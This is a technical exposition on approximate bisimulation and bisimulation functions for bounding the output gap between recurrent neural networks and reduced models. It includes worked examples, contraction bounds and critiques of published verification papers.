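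The model may also do things that the network cannot. Suppose the one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t)) starts between 0.7 and 0.95 and receives inputs between −0.5 and 0.5. The model has the same starting states, but at every step it can move to any number from 0.7 to 1, whatever the input. The model simulates the network exactly, since the network's next state is always within that range and the model can move to the same number. The model's output never falls below 0.7, so the network's doesn't either. But the model can exceed 0.99, while the network always stays below 0.987. If outputs above 0.99 were unsafe, the model would violate the safety property even though the network satisfies it.

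A violation found in the model carries over to the network if the network simulates the model and the violating output lies more than ε inside the unsafe set. The network rarely simulates a model with an added disturbance, because the disturbance is there to allow more behaviour than the network has. In practice, the violation can be checked by running the network from the corresponding starting state with the same inputs. If the network also enters the unsafe set, the violation is real. Otherwise, that violation was an artefact of the model, and the property remains undecided.

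Some reduced models neither simulate the network nor are simulated by it. Tamura and Tanaka's graphs of sampled transitions between regions may omit a transition that the network can make, and may also contain a path that the network cannot follow. For example, one sampled trajectory may go from region A to region B and another from B to C, even though no state in A leads to C through B.

Properties about what remains possible, such as "whatever has happened so far, it is still possible to reach −1", require a bisimulation. Systems A and B simulate each other, but this property holds for A until it has made its choice and fails for B as soon as B enters the committed state.

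### When a controller chooses the inputs

So far the inputs could be anything in the allowed range, but someone may want to use the reduced model to design them, for instance to steer a network from one attractor to another. Pola and Tabuada show that ordinary approximate bisimulation, in their version with different labels, can be misleading for this purpose. In their example, a controller chooses u between 1 and 2, and a disturbance v takes values between 0.4 and 1. The paper prints the dynamics as dx/dt = −2x + uv, but its numbers correspond to dx/dt = −2x + 2uv. When this system is sampled once per unit of time, it is approximately bisimilar, with precision 0.6, to a three-state model with outputs 0, 1 and 2.

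The aim is to leave the model's lowest state in one step, starting from x = 0. In the model, two labels achieve this, corresponding to u = 1 and u = 2, each with disturbance v = 1. The real system then reaches 0.865 or 1.73. But if v = 0.4, u = 1 takes the system only to 0.346, which corresponds only to the lowest state, while u = 2 takes it to 0.692 and still succeeds. The model provides no basis for preferring u = 2, because the definition treats the disturbance as if the designer could choose it too.

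An alternating simulation separates the two roles. Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, give the condition for a real system and an abstract one. For every related pair of states and every input available to the abstract system, there must be an input to the real system such that, whatever successor the real system then has, the abstract system has a successor related to it. In symbols, with x₁ for the real state and x₂ for the abstract one,

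∀u₂ ∃u₁ ∀x₁′ ∃x₂′ : (x₁′, x₂′) ∈ R.

The relation is called "alternating" because its definition alternates between "for every" and "there is". According to a published theorem, this relation lets one convert any controller for the abstract system into a controller for the real one.

For a recurrent network and a model with an added disturbance, the alternating condition often requires no extra proof. It holds with u₁ = u₂ if the model simulates the network under identical inputs and the network accepts every input the model accepts. The input design must work for every value of the model's disturbance, because the designer cannot choose which value matches the network.

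Running the converted controller may still take a lot of computation, because it has to keep track of a model state that matches the network's current one. A stricter relation, feedback refinement, reduces this work. It requires both systems to receive the same input, and every model state related to the network's new state to be a permitted successor in the model. The controller then only has to look up the current model state. But the controller applies the same input to all network states that share a model state. Calbert and colleagues warn that if trajectories from those states move apart, the model must allow many possible successors, and the control problem may become unsolvable.

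### What weaker measures leave open

The most common measure of fit is average prediction error. If a model's output is exact in 999 trials and wrong by 2 in the remaining one, its mean absolute error is 0.002. The precision in the contracting example was also 0.002, but it held for every trajectory, whereas a mean error of 0.002 allows a stored bit to have the wrong sign.

A small expected error at each time step also does not guarantee that a property holds at all times. Suppose that at every step the model is wrong by 1 with probability 0.01, independently of the other steps, and otherwise exact. The expected error is 0.01 at every step, but the chance of at least one error is more than 99 per cent over 500 steps and tends to 1 as the number of steps grows.

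In *Time-Uniform Universal Approximation and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bishop distinguishes approximating the map, or update rule, from approximating trajectories, because small one-step errors can grow over time. Theorems that a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function are about the map.

Bishop proves a result for trajectories over unlimited time under extra assumptions, mainly that the expected distance between trajectories from different starting states shrinks exponentially when both receive the same random inputs. His example is the Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a hidden state from noisy observations. He trained recurrent networks on sequences of 20 steps and tested them on 2,000. The error didn't build up when the hidden state decayed by a factor of 0.98 at each step, but it eventually did when the state grew by a factor of 1.001, which violates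 the theorem's assumptions. The theorem is closer to what a sound abstraction needs than a statement about the map, but it bounds only the expected error. It also shows that a good approximating network exists, but doesn't bound the error of a given reduced model.

Topological conjugacy is a stricter-sounding notion from dynamical systems theory. Two systems without inputs, with updates F and F̂, are conjugate if a continuous function φ with a continuous inverse maps the trajectories of one to those of the other, so that φ(F(h)) = F̂(φ(h)). Conjugate systems have the same number of fixed points, with corresponding basins. The Hartman–Grobman theorem gives a local version of conjugacy.

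Conjugacy doesn't restrict how far φ moves a state. The map 10 tanh(0.2g) is conjugate to tanh(2h) through φ(h) = 10h, but its attractors are at ±9.58 instead of ±0.958. If φ moves no state by more than ε, and each system's output is its state, the pairs (h, φ(h)) form an approximate bisimulation with precision ε.

Systems can also be approximately bisimilar without being conjugate. For example, the map 0.001 tanh(2000g) has three fixed points, while the map that sends every state to 0 has only one. If both systems start between −0.001 and 0.001, their outputs never differ by more than 0.002, so the extra fixed points don't matter for a safety margin of 0.1.

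Similarity scores are weaker still. Dynamical similarity analysis, a method from computational neuroscience, fits a linear system to recorded trajectories of each network, using past values as additional coordinates. It then rotates or reflects one fitted system to match the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining difference. Because it allows reflections, two copies of the one-unit network can get a perfect score when one stores +1 and the other −1, although their outputs are 1.9 apart. The score also depends on which trajectories were recorded, and it isn't in the units of the output, so it can't serve as ε. It may still help in choosing which reduced model is worth the effort of a proof.

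### "Approximate bisimulation" of feedforward networks

Two papers use the term "approximate bisimulation" for feedforward networks, which compute an output from an input in one pass through a series of layers. These networks have no state that evolves in time, so the results bound a different quantity than they would for recurrent networks.

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) relates nodes within each layer of a single network. Two nodes may belong to the same group if they have the same activation function, their biases differ by at most δ, and the total weights they receive from each group in the previous layer differ by at most δ. Merging each group into one node produces a smaller network. With δ = 0, the smaller network computes exactly the same function as the original, and there is a unique smallest network of this kind. With δ > 0, there may be no single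 best grouping. In one of Prabhakar's examples, a node can merge with either of two others, but those two differ too much for all three to merge, so the relation is not transitive, as with fixed precisions.

Prabhakar bounds the difference between the outputs of the original and the merged network by

b ((2a)^k − 1) / (2a − 1),

where k is the number of layers, b is proportional to δ and also depends on the size of the input, and a is the number of nodes in the widest layer times the largest weight times the steepest slope of the activation function. (The paper prints 2/a for 2a in the numerator, but the recursion in its proof gives 2a.) With ten nodes per layer, a largest weight of 0.5, a slope of 1 and five layers, the bound is about 11,000 times b. If one treated each time step of a recurrent network as another layer, this factor would grow exponentially with the number of steps unless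 a was below one half.

In *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks*, Xiang and Shao (2022) bound the largest difference between the outputs of two feedforward networks that receive the same input, over a whole set of inputs. They merge the networks into one that outputs this difference, then use existing software to overestimate the set of values the difference can take.

They tested this on 27 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each original had six hidden layers of 50 units, and each compressed version had two layers of ten. Checking a safety property on the compressed versions, with an allowance for the error bound, showed that 18 of the originals were safe. The check was inconclusive for the other nine, and verifying those originals directly showed that six were safe and three unsafe. For one network, the check took 0.19 seconds on the compressed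 version and 463 seconds on the original, but the error bound was too large for the compressed version to show whether the original was safe.

Neither paper deals with recurrent networks, but Xiang and Shao's method could provide part of a proof about them. One can apply it to the update rules of a recurrent network and its reduced model if the two have the same state variables and both rules are feedforward networks that the software can handle. The method then gives an upper bound on the one-step mismatch η over a bounded set of states and inputs.

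## Searching for a bisimulation function

The relation R was easy to guess in the contracting one-unit example, but it rarely is for larger systems. Girard and Pappas therefore look for a function that assigns a number to every pair of states, and let R be the set of pairs whose number is below some threshold.

### From a function to a relation

A bisimulation function V assigns a non-negative number, possibly infinite, to each pair (h, g) of a network state and a model state. For every pair it must satisfy three conditions:

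1. V(h, g) is at least the distance between the outputs of h and g.
2. For every transition of the network from h to h′ under an input u, the model has a transition from g to some g′ under the same u with V(h′, g′) ≤ V(h, g).
3. The same holds with the roles of the two systems exchanged.

Now take all pairs with V(h, g) ≤ ε, which mathematicians call a level set of V. By condition 1, the outputs of any such pair are at most ε apart. By conditions 2 and 3, either system can answer any move of the other so that the new value of V is no larger than the old one, and therefore still at most ε. The new pair is then in the same level set, so the level set is an approximate bisimulation with precision ε. (Girard and Pappas also require the level sets to be closed, which ensures that a best answering move exists.)

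A single function V gives a relation for every ε. If each network state has a fixed partner, the precision is the largest value of V over the starting pairs. If the partners can be chosen freely, each starting state of either system gets the partner with the smallest V, and the precision is the largest of these values.

In the contracting example, the network is h(t+1) = tanh(0.5h(t)) and the model is g(t+1) = tanh(0.5g(t)) − 0.001. The function V = max(|h − g|, 0.002) is a bisimulation function, because a distance above 0.002 shrinks at the next step and a distance below 0.002 stays below it. The distance |h − g| alone isn't one, because it grows from 0 to 0.001 in one step when both states start at 0. The floor of 0.002 accounts for the error that the model adds at each step, and |h − g| accounts for the initial difference, which shrinks over time.

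Girard and Pappas prove that a smallest bisimulation function always exists for the systems they call regular, and they give a procedure that approaches it. The procedure starts with the distance between the current outputs. In each round, it replaces the value at every pair of states with the larger of that distance and the highest value that one system's next move can lead to when the other system's move is chosen to keep the value as low as possible. With finitely many states, the procedure finishes after finitely many rounds. For two deterministic systems, the limit is the largest output gap that any input sequence can produce from that pair. This is the quantity we wanted to bound, but nobody can compute it for most networks, so in practice people look for a larger bisimulation function with a simple formula.

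### The test for two differential equations

Suppose that the network and the model both run in continuous time without a changing input, as dx₁/dt = f₁(x₁) and dx₂/dt = f₂(x₂), with outputs G₁(x₁) and G₂(x₂). Write f for the combined rule (f₁, f₂). The test asks for a differentiable function p of both states such that, for all x₁ and x₂,

p(x₁, x₂) ≥ |G₁(x₁) − G₂(x₂)|²  and  ∇p · f ≤ 0.

Here ∇p is the gradient of p, the list of its derivatives with respect to every coordinate of both states. By the chain rule, ∇p · f is the rate at which p changes as the two systems run side by side. The second inequality therefore means that p never increases, and together the two give

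|output gap at time t|² ≤ p at time t ≤ p at time 0.

Taking square roots shows that the output gap never exceeds the starting value of √p. Each system has only one possible state after a given time, so conditions 2 and 3 are the same, and √p is a bisimulation function. The test uses the squared distance because the distance itself has no derivative where the outputs coincide.

Control theorists have long used Lyapunov functions, which decrease along a system's trajectories, to prove that the system settles at a fixed point. If one of our two systems stays at a fixed point, the test for a bisimulation function becomes a weak version of Lyapunov's condition for the other system. Much of the software for finding Lyapunov functions therefore works for bisimulation functions too.

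If both systems receive the same changing input u, then f depends on u and the second inequality must hold for every allowed u. Girard and Pappas, in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems*, require only that, for every input to one system, some input to the other keeps p from increasing. This weaker condition suits unknown disturbances, but, as with time labels, the model may match the network while receiving a different input.

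A bisimulation function can also compare two copies of the same system. *A composition theorem for bisimulation functions* (2013) connects this case with incremental stability, in which close starting states and close inputs lead to close trajectories. A single simulation then gives bounds on all neighbouring trajectories, since a trajectory that starts near the simulated one can't move further from it than the starting value of V.

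### Linear systems

Suppose the network follows dx₁/dt = −x₁, the model follows dx₂/dt = −2x₂, and each outputs its state. If both start at 1, the gap begins at 0, rises to 0.25, and then fades. The squared distance (x₁ − x₂)² fails the second inequality because it grows at first. A small addition repairs it:

p = (x₁ − x₂)² + 0.03 (x₁ + x₂)².

This p never increases from any starting pair. At the pair (1, 1) its square root is about 0.35, so the method proves a bound of about 0.35, while the true maximum is 0.25.

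For larger linear systems, x is the vector that stacks the two states, A is the matrix that drives both systems, and C is the matrix that maps x to the difference between their outputs. One looks for a p of the form xᵀMx. The two inequalities then require M − CᵀC and −(AᵀM + MA) to be positive semidefinite, meaning the quadratic expressions they define are never negative. Software can solve such conditions efficiently. One can also set M = CᵀC + N and solve the Lyapunov equation AᵀN + NA = −Q for N, with Q large enough to offset any growth in the squared output gap.

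Girard and Pappas prove that this search always succeeds if both systems are stable, meaning that every trajectory decays to zero. Any two stable linear systems that start from bounded sets are therefore approximately bisimilar with some finite precision ε, even if they are unrelated. So only the size of ε, and not the existence of the relation, can be evidence that one system explains the other.

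With bounded disturbances, V again needs a floor. In one of their examples, the first system is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u₁, with u₁ anywhere from 0 to 1, and the second is dx₂/dt = −x₂. The bisimulation function is max(|x₁ − x₂|, 1). The floor can't be lower than 1 because a constant u₁ = 1 drives x₁ towards 1 while x₂ goes to 0.

Unstable systems are harder because a difference along an unstable direction usually grows without bound, so no V can be finite for all pairs. Girard and Pappas handle this by requiring an exact bisimulation between the unstable parts of the two systems and allowing error only in the stable parts. When simplifying the linear system around a saddle, we may therefore drop attracting directions but must reproduce the effect of the repelling ones exactly.

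One test used a linear system with 100 variables and six unstable directions. A model that kept only those six directions had too large an error bound to show that the system was safe, but a ten-variable model was accurate enough to show it. Computing the reachable outputs took 51 seconds for the full system and about four seconds for the ten-variable model, including the search for the bisimulation function.

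The same method could shrink the 1,000-variable linear systems that Sussillo and Barak found around their network's attractors. It would bound the error from that reduction, but not the error from linearising the network, which is usually the more doubtful step.

### Sums of squares for polynomial systems

For nonlinear systems, the two inequalities are generally hard to check over all states. For deterministic systems, Girard and Pappas proposed replacing them with a stricter condition that software can verify. This condition applies when f, the outputs and p are all polynomials.

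In the linear example, the rate at which p decreases is 2.06x₁² − 5.82x₁x₂ + 4.12x₂². It isn't obvious that this expression can never be negative. But it is approximately equal to

2.06 (x₁ − 1.413x₂)² + 0.009x₂²,

and a sum of squares can't be negative. The stricter condition is that both p − |G₁ − G₂|² and −∇p · f can be written as sums of squares of polynomials.

To find such a sum, one lists the products of variables up to half the polynomial's degree in a vector m. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀQm for some positive semidefinite matrix Q. The coefficients of p are also unknown, but they enter the equations linearly, so a solver can search for p and both matrices at once. This is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem in which every local optimum is also global.

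Being a sum of squares is sufficient for a polynomial to be nonnegative, but not necessary. For example, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 is never negative but is not a sum of squares. The solver also works with rounded numbers, so its answer becomes a proof only after someone checks it in exact arithmetic or shows that it holds by a margin larger than the rounding error.

Size is a more serious obstacle. If p is quadratic and f has degree 7, then m contains all monomials up to degree 4. There are 15 monomials when comparing two one-neuron systems and 210 when comparing two three-neuron systems. Comparing a 100-unit network with a two-variable model would give about five million, and Q would have that many rows. Only a method that exploited special structure in the network could handle a problem of this size.

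The test as stated covers all real states, but we need it only on an invariant region, a set that the systems can't leave. If r is a polynomial that is non-negative on the region, we can look for another sum of squares s such that −∇p · f − s r is also a sum of squares. Then −∇p · f is non-negative wherever r is, so p doesn't increase on the region, though it may increase outside it.

Engineers can use the same search to make a system follow its reduced model. In *Continuous Abstraction of Nonlinear Systems using Sum-of-Squares Programming*, Smith, Yin and Arcak (2019) use a low-dimensional model to generate a reference trajectory, then compute both a controller that keeps the full system near that trajectory and a function that bounds the error. But someone explaining a trained network can't add a controller to make the explanation true, so the search has to find an error bound for the dynamics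 the network already has.

### Learning a candidate and checking it

One can also learn V from samples and then use a solver to check it over the whole region. The learner finds a function that meets the conditions on sampled pairs of states, and the solver then searches the region for a pair that violates one. If it finds such a pair, the learner adds it to the samples and fits V again. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, V is a bisimulation function on the whole region, even though it was learned from finitely many samples.

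In the contracting example, the learner might propose V = |h − g| from samples with large distances. The solver would refute it with the pair (0, 0), whose distance grows to 0.001. If the learner then proposed max(|h − g|, 0.001), the solver could return the pair (0.001, 0), whose distance grows to 0.0015. The solver would accept max(|h − g|, 0.002).

Abate, Giacobbe and Schnitzer built such a system for exact relations in *Bisimulation Learning* (2024). It learns a decision tree that sorts infinitely many states into a few classes. For each class, it also learns a function that counts down until the system being analyzed leaves that class. Both the learner and the checker use a satisfiability solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that there are none. If no tree of the current size fits the samples, the learner adds another layer to the tree.

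One example is a program that takes two integers and repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger until they are equal. The learned classes separate the inputs on which it stops from those on which it runs forever. In a clock-synchronisation protocol with 250 million states, learning the relation and checking two properties took about 1.6 seconds. An established tool, nuXmv, took 193 seconds for one of the properties and exceeded the 500-second limit on the other.

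These systems have integer states and no inputs, and the relation ignores how many steps a system spends in a class, so it couldn't support a claim that a network responds within ten steps. The loop would still work for recurrent networks. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, presents it as a general way to find certificates, which are functions whose existence proves a property. He contrasts certificates with finite abstractions, which tend to be either slow to compute or very large. His learner trains a neural network on samples, while the checker uses full knowledge of the system's equations. We have that knowledge for a trained recurrent network because we know every weight.

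Checking V for a recurrent network would be easiest if the network, the model and V were all piecewise linear, because the solver could then handle each combination of regions exactly. With tanh units, the solver would have to replace tanh with upper and lower bounds. In both cases, the computation required can grow steeply with the number of units.

Another way to extend a check from samples to a whole region is to bound how fast the conditions can change between samples. If a condition holds with some margin at every point of a fine enough grid, it also holds between the points. But a grid with a spacing of 0.01 over the range from −1 to 1 in five variables has about 320 billion points.

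Nadali, Trivedi and Zamani learn relations between systems with random behaviour in *Stochastic Neural Simulation Relations for Control Transfer*, so that a controller designed for one system can be transferred to another. If certain validity conditions hold, the method gives a probabilistic guarantee that the outputs of the two controlled systems stay close over unlimited time, without separate verification. They report four case studies. A safety claim based on this guarantee would have to include the probability of failure.

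In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a neural network to bound the gap between a mathematical model and a detailed simulator. The bound covers the entire state space, including states without data. They demonstrate the method on a wheeled robot and a pendulum. A similar function could show where a reduced model departs most from a network, but it would be a bisimulation function only if it also met the conditions on successive states.

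### The direct trial on recurrent networks

In *Dynamic network functional comparison via approximate-bisimulation*, Donnarumma, Murano and Prevete (2015) searched for bisimulation functions between recurrent networks. No one appears to have tried this since. Prabhakar uses the same term in work on feedforward networks, as do Xiang and Shao.

They compared pairs of networks with one, two or three neurons each. A one-neuron network follows

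dx/dt = −x + wσ(x) + I,

where w is the weight of the neuron's connection to itself, I is a constant input, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The output is x itself. The two networks in a pair had the same number of neurons but different weights or inputs. Donnarumma and colleagues set the weights by hand or at random, with no training on a task, so the trial is about comparing small networks rather than explaining a trained one.

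The sigmoid isn't a polynomial, so they replaced it with a degree-8 polynomial, fitted by least squares on the interval from −30 to 30 with a mean error of 0.063. They then searched for a quadratic p with six coefficients, subject to the sum-of-squares conditions, minimizing p on the starting states.

In the first set of comparisons, I was 0, one network had weight −15, and the other had a weight from −16 to −20. All starting states were between −1 and 1. The first row of numbers below gives the bounds for pairs that start at the same state, and the second gives the bounds for pairs that may start at different states. The last row gives the distance between the original networks once they have settled, which follows from the sigmoid equation.

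| Weight of the second network | −16 | −17 | −18 | −19 | −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, equal starts | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Bound, unequal starts | 2.73 | 3.14 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.63 |
| Distance after settling | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The bounds grow with the difference in weight, as expected. If the two networks can start in different states, no bound can be below 2, because one may start at −1 and the other at 1.

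Donnarumma and colleagues checked the bounds by simulating the original sigmoid networks. For each comparison with equal starts, they ran 500 solutions from different starting states and recorded the largest gap at each moment. The gap never exceeded the bound in these simulations or in those for the other comparisons. This supports the bounds only weakly, because they are several times larger than the distances at which these networks settle.

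The proof covers only the polynomial systems. Donnarumma and colleagues leave combining the error from the polynomial approximation with the bisimulation bound to future work, and that error is not small. With a weight of −15, the mean error of 0.063 changes dx/dt by about 0.95. The error is much larger near −1.92, where the sigmoid network settles. There the sigmoid is 0.13 but the fitted polynomial is about 0.34, which changes dx/dt by about 3.1. The polynomial system settles at −3.36.

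So the polynomial system ends up 1.4 away from the network it replaces, which is more than any of the equal-start bounds. For the weights −15 and −16, adding the bound of 0.20 to the distances between each network and its polynomial version gives a total of at least 3.1, even though the two networks settle only 0.05 apart. Negative weights also make trajectories of the sigmoid network converge, so we can bound the gap directly, without any polynomial.

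The negative weights cause a further problem. The highest power in the fitted polynomial is x⁷, with a coefficient of about −3 × 10⁻¹⁰. When multiplied by a negative weight, this term pushes large states outwards, and at weight −15 any state above about 36 diverges to infinity. If one system diverges while the other stays at rest, their distance exceeds any finite bound, so no quadratic p can pass the test for all pairs of states. The bounds could still be correct on an invariant region around the starting states, but Donnarumma and colleagues don't specify one for the test. Perhaps the solver treated the coefficient as zero because it was so small.

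They also tried two pairs of networks that they describe as having three fixed points each, two of them attractors. The bound was 22.76 for the pair with I = −2.5 and weights 6 and 7, and 32.26 for the pair with I = −5 and weights 10 and 11. Both bounds are too loose to be informative. A sigmoid is always between 0 and 1, so an activation that starts between I and I + w stays there. The activations in the first pair therefore stay between −2.5 and 4.5 and can't be more than 7 apart, while those in the second stay between −5 and 6 and can't be more than 11 apart.

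No small bound was possible for the second pair, because each network has two attractors and the two networks can settle at different ones. If both start at −0.1, the one with weight 10 settles near −4.9 and the one with weight 11 near 6.0, almost 11 apart. The first pair, however, is not bistable with the parameters given. A network with weight 6 has three fixed points only if I is between about −3.42 and −2.58, and one with weight 7 only if I is between about −4.22 and −2.78. The input of −2.5 is just outside both ranges.

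The polynomial loses the bistability of the second pair as well. A one-neuron system can have several fixed points only if its weight times the slope of its activation function exceeds 1 somewhere. The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at zero, so a weight of 10 or 11 meets this condition. The polynomial's slope is at most 0.086 on the fitted interval, so the product stays below 1 for both weights. The polynomial version of the network with weight 10 settles at 0, the point that separates the two basins of the original. The trial therefore never tested a bisimulation function on a system with two attractors, although the simulations included such networks.

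Donnarumma and colleagues compared pairs of networks with two or three neurons each. Both networks in a pair had the same random weights between 0 and 1 and the same starting state, with each activation between 0 and 1, but the second received a constant extra input. Over 30 repetitions, the mean bounds for extra inputs of 0.1, 1 and 10 were 0.19, 1.9 and 14.7 for two neurons, and 13, 20 and 36 for three.

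The two-neuron bounds are good. The extra input alone eventually separates each pair of activations by at least its own size, so the distance over both neurons must reach at least 0.14, 1.4 and 14.1. For three neurons, an elementary argument gives tighter bounds than the search. All activations stay positive, so each sigmoid is between 0.5 and 1, and the weights into a neuron add up to at most 3. Each activation can therefore differ by at most 1.5 plus the extra input. This limits the distance over all three neurons to 2.8, 4.3 and 19.9, well below the search's bounds of 13, 20 and 36, so the method is already uninformative at three neurons.

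Some of these difficulties come from the polynomial fit, which isn't necessary. If we treat r = σ(x) as a second variable, its equation is dr/dt = r(1 − r) dx/dt, and the network becomes

dx/dt = −x + wr + I,  dr/dt = r(1 − r)(−x + wr + I).

Both right-hand sides are polynomials, and there is no approximation error. For tanh, the corresponding factor is 1 − r². However, every unit adds a variable, and the test must cover combinations of x and r that the network never produces, unless added constraints exclude them.

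Donnarumma and colleagues point out that a failed search leaves open whether a bisimulation function exists. There may be one that isn't the square root of a quadratic, or the inequalities may hold even though the expressions in them aren't sums of squares. To show that no relation with precision ε contains a given pair of starting states of two deterministic systems, one needs a simulation from that pair, under the same inputs, in which the outputs differ by more than ε.

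## Bounding the gap when the network forgets its starting state

The methods in the last section search for a bisimulation function while assuming little about the two systems. The search is unnecessary if differences between the network's states die out over time. In that case, the distance between the network's state and the model's, or a fixed minimum value, whichever is larger, is a bisimulation function. This is why max(|h − g|, 0.002) worked for the one-unit network with weight 0.5, and the argument extends to networks of any size.

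### Incremental stability and contraction

A system is incrementally stable if any two of its trajectories under the same inputs converge, whatever states they start from. The control theorist David Angeli gave a precise definition in 2002, which Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, restate. For two trajectories h and k with the same inputs, it requires

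|h(t) − k(t)| ≤ β(|h(0) − k(0)|, t),

where β increases with the starting distance and falls to zero over time. A stronger version, incremental input-to-state stability, also covers two copies that receive different inputs. It adds a term to the right-hand side that depends on the largest difference between the inputs and vanishes when they agree.

Contraction is a simpler and stricter requirement on single steps. A network contracts at rate λ if, for all states h and k and every allowed input u,

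|F(h, u) − F(k, u)| ≤ λ |h − k|, with λ < 1.

After t steps the distance is at most λᵗ times its initial value, so every contracting network is incrementally stable. In continuous time the factor is e^(−ct) for some rate c > 0.

Incremental stability allows the distance between two trajectories to grow before it shrinks, while contraction requires it to shrink at every step. For example, suppose a linear system takes the state (a, b) to (0.5a + 10b, 0.5b). All differences eventually fade, but a difference of 1 in b produces a difference of 10 in a at the next step. The system contracts if we instead measure distance as the larger of |a| and 40|b|, because each step then reduces the distance to three quarters or less. Proving contraction therefore often means finding a suitable distance.

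Stability of a fixed point is a much weaker property than incremental stability. For a network with inputs, neither the eigenvalues at a fixed point nor a proof that every state reaches it can establish incremental stability. For example, at zero input, the network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) − 0.6 + u(t)) has one fixed point, and every starting state leads to it. But a constant input of 0.6 cancels the −0.6, so the update becomes tanh(2h), which has two attractors. Two copies of the network that start at 0.1 and −0.1 then end up 1.9 apart.

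### The bound

Let F be the network's update rule and F̂ the reduced model's, and suppose for now that both have the same state variables. Suppose also that the network contracts at rate λ and that the one-step mismatch is at most η. We can split the gap after one step into two parts by asking where the network would go from the model's state:

|F(h, u) − F̂(g, u)| ≤ |F(h, u) − F(g, u)| + |F(g, u) − F̂(g, u)| ≤ λ|h − g| + η.

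The first part is the old gap after the network shrinks it, and the second is the new error. If ε = η/(1 − λ) and the gap is at most ε, the next gap is at most λε + η = ε. The set of all pairs with |h − g| ≤ ε is therefore an approximate bisimulation with precision ε, provided that each system outputs its state. If the gap starts at a larger value d, it is at most λᵗd + (1 − λᵗ)ε after t steps, and this bound falls toward ε as t grows.

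In continuous time, if the two rates of change differ by at most η from the same state and input, the corresponding precision is η/c. If the output is a readout of the state, the gap between outputs is at most ε times the largest factor by which the readout can magnify a difference, plus any difference between the two readouts.

Only one of the two systems has to contract. The inequality above uses the network's contraction and the mismatch at the model's states. We could also split the gap at the state the model would reach from the network's current state, which uses the model's contraction and the mismatch at the network's states. This second form suits a model with fewer variables than the network. If a map P takes network states to reduced states, the mismatch η is the largest value of |P(F(h, u)) − F̂(P(h), u)|, and the gap between P(h) and the model's state g stays below η/(1 − λ)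 when the model contracts at rate λ.

Either way, η has to hold over every state the relevant system can reach, which requires an invariant region rather than a set of sampled states. The contraction inequality also has to hold for each pair of states being compared. If λ comes from a bound on the Jacobian, the line segment between the two states must lie in the region where that bound holds.

Changing the distance also affects η. In the linear system above, the distance gives b a weight of 40, so a mismatch of 0.01 in b contributes 0.4 to η. With λ = 0.75, the bound is 1.6. Such a mismatch can cause a gap of at most 0.4 in a, so the bound is four times too large, and no other weight on b gives a smaller bound.

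### A one-unit example

Let the network be

h(t+1) = 0.5 tanh(h(t)) + u(t),

with inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, and let the reduced model be its linearisation at zero,

g(t+1) = 0.5 g(t) + u(t).

Both start at 0 and output their state. The network's state stays between −0.844 and 0.844 because, from anywhere in that range, the largest possible next state is 0.5 tanh(0.844) + 0.5 = 0.844. The lower limit follows by symmetry.

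From the same state h and the same input, the next states differ by 0.5|h − tanh(h)|. This increases with the size of h, so its largest value in the region is 0.5(0.844 − 0.688), or 0.078. The linear model contracts at rate 0.5, and therefore

ε = 0.078 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.156.

The gap starts at 0, so it never exceeds 0.156 under any sequence of allowed inputs.

No smaller bound is possible. Under a constant input of 0.5, the model's states are 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on towards 1, while the network's are 0.5, 0.731, 0.812 and so on towards 0.844, so the gap approaches 0.156. A test with rapidly changing inputs would show a much smaller gap. If the input alternates between 0.5 and −0.5, the two systems settle into cycles that stay within about 0.004 of each other.

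The other form of the argument gives a looser bound here. The network also contracts at rate 0.5, but we must then measure the mismatch at the model's states, which range from −1 to 1. The mismatch is 0.119 at the ends of that range, so the bound becomes 0.238.

The linearisation isn't the best linear model for this purpose either, because it is most accurate at zero and least accurate at the ends of the region. If we replace its slope of 0.5 with 0.43, the mismatch on the network's region is at most 0.019, and the precision is 0.019/0.57, or 0.033. The new model predicts the response to tiny inputs less well, but its worst error is almost five times smaller.

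### Finite models

The same inequality shows that an incrementally stable system has a finite approximation whenever its states stay in a bounded region. We can build one for the one-unit network by computing its next state and rounding it to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Rounding changes the state by at most 0.05 per step, so the precision is 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1. Starting from 0, the rounded system visits only the 17 multiples of 0.1 from −0.8 to 0.8, and each has 11 possible successors. A program can check every path through this graph, which has a proven precision, unlike a graph of sampled transitions.

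Pola and colleagues prove the general result for differential equations with inputs. They sample the system at intervals of τ, place a grid with spacing δ over its states, and replace the inputs with a grid of spacing μ. For systems that are incrementally input-to-state stable, the sampled system and its grid model are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if

β(ε, τ) + γ(μ) + δ/2 ≤ ε.

The first term is what remains of the old gap after one time step, the second is the effect of using a slightly different input, and the third is the rounding error. With contraction and exact inputs, the condition reduces to λε + δ/2 ≤ ε, which is our bound with η = δ/2. A long enough time step and fine enough grids satisfy the condition for any desired precision.

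The example is a pendulum with friction, controlled by a torque. For angles and angular velocities between −1 and 1, a grid with spacing 0.4 gives 25 states. The time step is 2 seconds, in which a difference between two trajectories shrinks to at most a tenth of its initial size. The three terms are about 0.024, 0.024 and 0.2, so their sum is just within the target precision of 0.25. The guarantee applies only at the sampling times. Between them the gap may be larger, because the same estimate allows a difference to grow at first to as much as six times its initial size.

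Pola and colleagues also show why some form of stability is necessary. Suppose the unstable system dx/dt = x had an approximately bisimilar model with a countable number of states. There are more real numbers than model states, so two different starting values would have to be matched to the same model state. The distance between their trajectories grows without limit, so eventually no single model output can be within ε of both. The theorem doesn't need convergence over all pairs of states, because the proof only compares states that are at most ε apart.

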